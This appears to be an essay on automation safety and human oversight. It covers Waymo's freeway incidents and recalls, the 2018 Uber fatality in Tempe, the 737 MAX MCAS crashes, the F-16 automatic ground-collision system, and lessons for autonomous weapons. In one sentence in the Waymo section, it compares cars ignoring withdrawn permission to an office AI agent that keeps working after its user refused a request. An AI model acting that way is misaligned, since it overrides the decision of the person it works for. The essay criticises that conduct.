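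The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company then announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), one over closed lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls involved 4,488 cars, the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

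Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash rate even if the rate had included freeways. A crash rate does not count a car that speeds past road workers and happens to hit nobody. The cars also failed to recognise that someone had withdrawn permission to use a road, a skill that a list of driving tasks could easily omit. A row of cones or a police officer's raised hand can withdraw that permission. An office agent makes a similar mistake when it keeps working after its user has refused a request.

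The first recall did not prevent a repeat, so the state closed the freeways to the car, a limit that did not depend on the car's decisions. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can also declare a temporary no-entry zone, which any driverless car already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. Like a geographic limit on a drone, such a zone works only if somebody knows about the danger in time.

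### What remote staff decide

Waymo's cars can contact a person when they encounter something unusual, through a service the company calls fleet response. Waymo explained in 2024 that staff can tell a car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or propose a path. The car's software weighs the answer and stays in control of the driving.

Here the person supplies information and the car makes the consequential decision, which reverses the usual arrangement for a drone. One advantage is that a slow radio link does not leave the car without a driver. But the car has to detect when it needs help, and misclassifying a closed lane as open would not trigger a request.

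The crash figures cover the cars and their remote helpers together, so they cannot show how safe the cars would be without the helpers' guidance.

### The supervising driver in Tempe

Most automated driving still relies on a person in the driver's seat. The partial automation sold to the public steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay alert and take over when necessary. IIHS warns that this supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

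The best-documented failure of such supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

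| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her past movements at each change |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
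| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If full automatic braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe, and the design left that to the operator. But the operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

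The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company had done little to counter the complacency this repetition encourages. An operator relying on the car's alert would have had a fifth of a second to react.

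Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A simple, separate braking system would probably have been a better safeguard that night than the human operator. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and changed its own software to keep an object's history when the software relabeled it.

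### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed that the angle was too large, the software tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds at a time.

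The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Pilots could interrupt it with thumb switches on the control column. It could start again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor's reading was still high. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the tail from moving in the opposite direction, but Boeing disabled this protection for MCAS.

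On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's transport safety committee found that a replacement sensor had been reading 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after another false reading activated MCAS.

Pilots could stop MCAS completely with two switches on the centre console. A different Lion Air crew had done so the day before the first crash, in the same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so a crew had to work out what was happening while several alarms were going off.

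The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted tail movement without the sensor failure that would cause it, so its test crews never faced the accompanying alarms. Boeing had rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". MCAS was easy to mistake for a minor aid to flying because it only adjusted the aircraft's pitch.

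The Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with software changes that kept MCAS but limited the harm it could do. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once for each high reading, and never too strongly for pilots to counter with the column alone.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

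The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. According to Air Force figures, flying a working aircraft into the ground had accounted for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In these crashes, pilots lost consciousness in hard turns, became disoriented or concentrated too long on a target.

The system continually predicts where the aircraft would go if it began a recovery at that moment and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When there is almost no room left, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. An alert pilot can override it from the control stick. Its engineers had three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground.

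In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn, and the jet dived at more than 600 knots until its automatic recovery system pulled it up. By 2019 officials had credited the system with saving at least seven pilots, and the count has risen since. These cases have no control group, but it is hard to see how an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would have survived without it.

### Why one takeover saves and another kills

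MCAS and the F-16 system both move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, so the amount of autonomy cannot explain why MCAS killed people while the F-16 system saved lives.

| | Original MCAS | F-16 system |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | One high sensor reading, repeatedly | A predicted crash with almost no time left |
| Protection against bad data | None, because it ignored the second sensor | Checks on its navigation data |
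| How pilots override it | Two switches, once they have diagnosed the fault | An override on the control stick |
| When pilots have time to act | After it intervenes, while it keeps restarting | Until the last moment before it intervenes |

How much time the person has to act seems most important. Uber and Boeing both relied on a person to back up a machine by noticing a fault and correcting it within seconds. In the F-16, a machine backs up the pilot, as Fitts's group recommended in 1951. The pilot has the whole dive to act, and the machine intervenes only when waiting any longer would be fatal.

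A late trigger also reduces false alarms, because most pilots have already pulled up by then. Uber tried to avoid false alarms by delaying the braking, but did not ensure that a backup would act quickly enough to cover the delay. Redundancy also needs careful design. Uber's car had radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras, but its software kept discarding the information they had provided about Herzberg's movements.

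### How much of this applies to weapons

Unlike the terrain an F-16 must avoid, an enemy tries to deceive a weapon by building decoys, jamming signals and studying how it identifies targets. Waymo's record is informative because traffic in Phoenix mostly stays the same from day to day, whereas a targeting system's error rate can change as soon as the enemy learns how it works. Extra sensors help less against deliberate deception, since two cameras will both record the same inflatable launcher. A radar or heat sensor might expose the decoy, at least until the enemy improves it.

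Success is also harder to measure for weapons than for driverless cars. Every injury counts against a driverless car, and someone usually reports it. A weapon is supposed to cause harm, so investigators have to establish who was hit and whether the attack was lawful before they can count an error. Armed forces are unlikely to gain experience comparable to 271 million miles of driving, and test-range results are a poor substitute.

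The F-16 system's emergency action, a pull-up, is also almost always safe. Doing it by mistake spoils a manoeuvre, whereas a mistaken missile launch can kill the crew of a friendly jet, as happened with the Patriot in 2003.

The design therefore transfers best to machines that prevent a strike. A weapon could automatically break off its attack if it lost track of its approved target or if two sensors disagreed about what the target was. An enemy who learned the rule might try to trigger it, so commanders would have to accept some failed attacks. The civilian record is more encouraging for steering, and it supports automating flight in conditions where the military has measured how often the aircraft crashes. However, an armed drone over a city needs a much lower crash rate than an unarmed one over an empty field.
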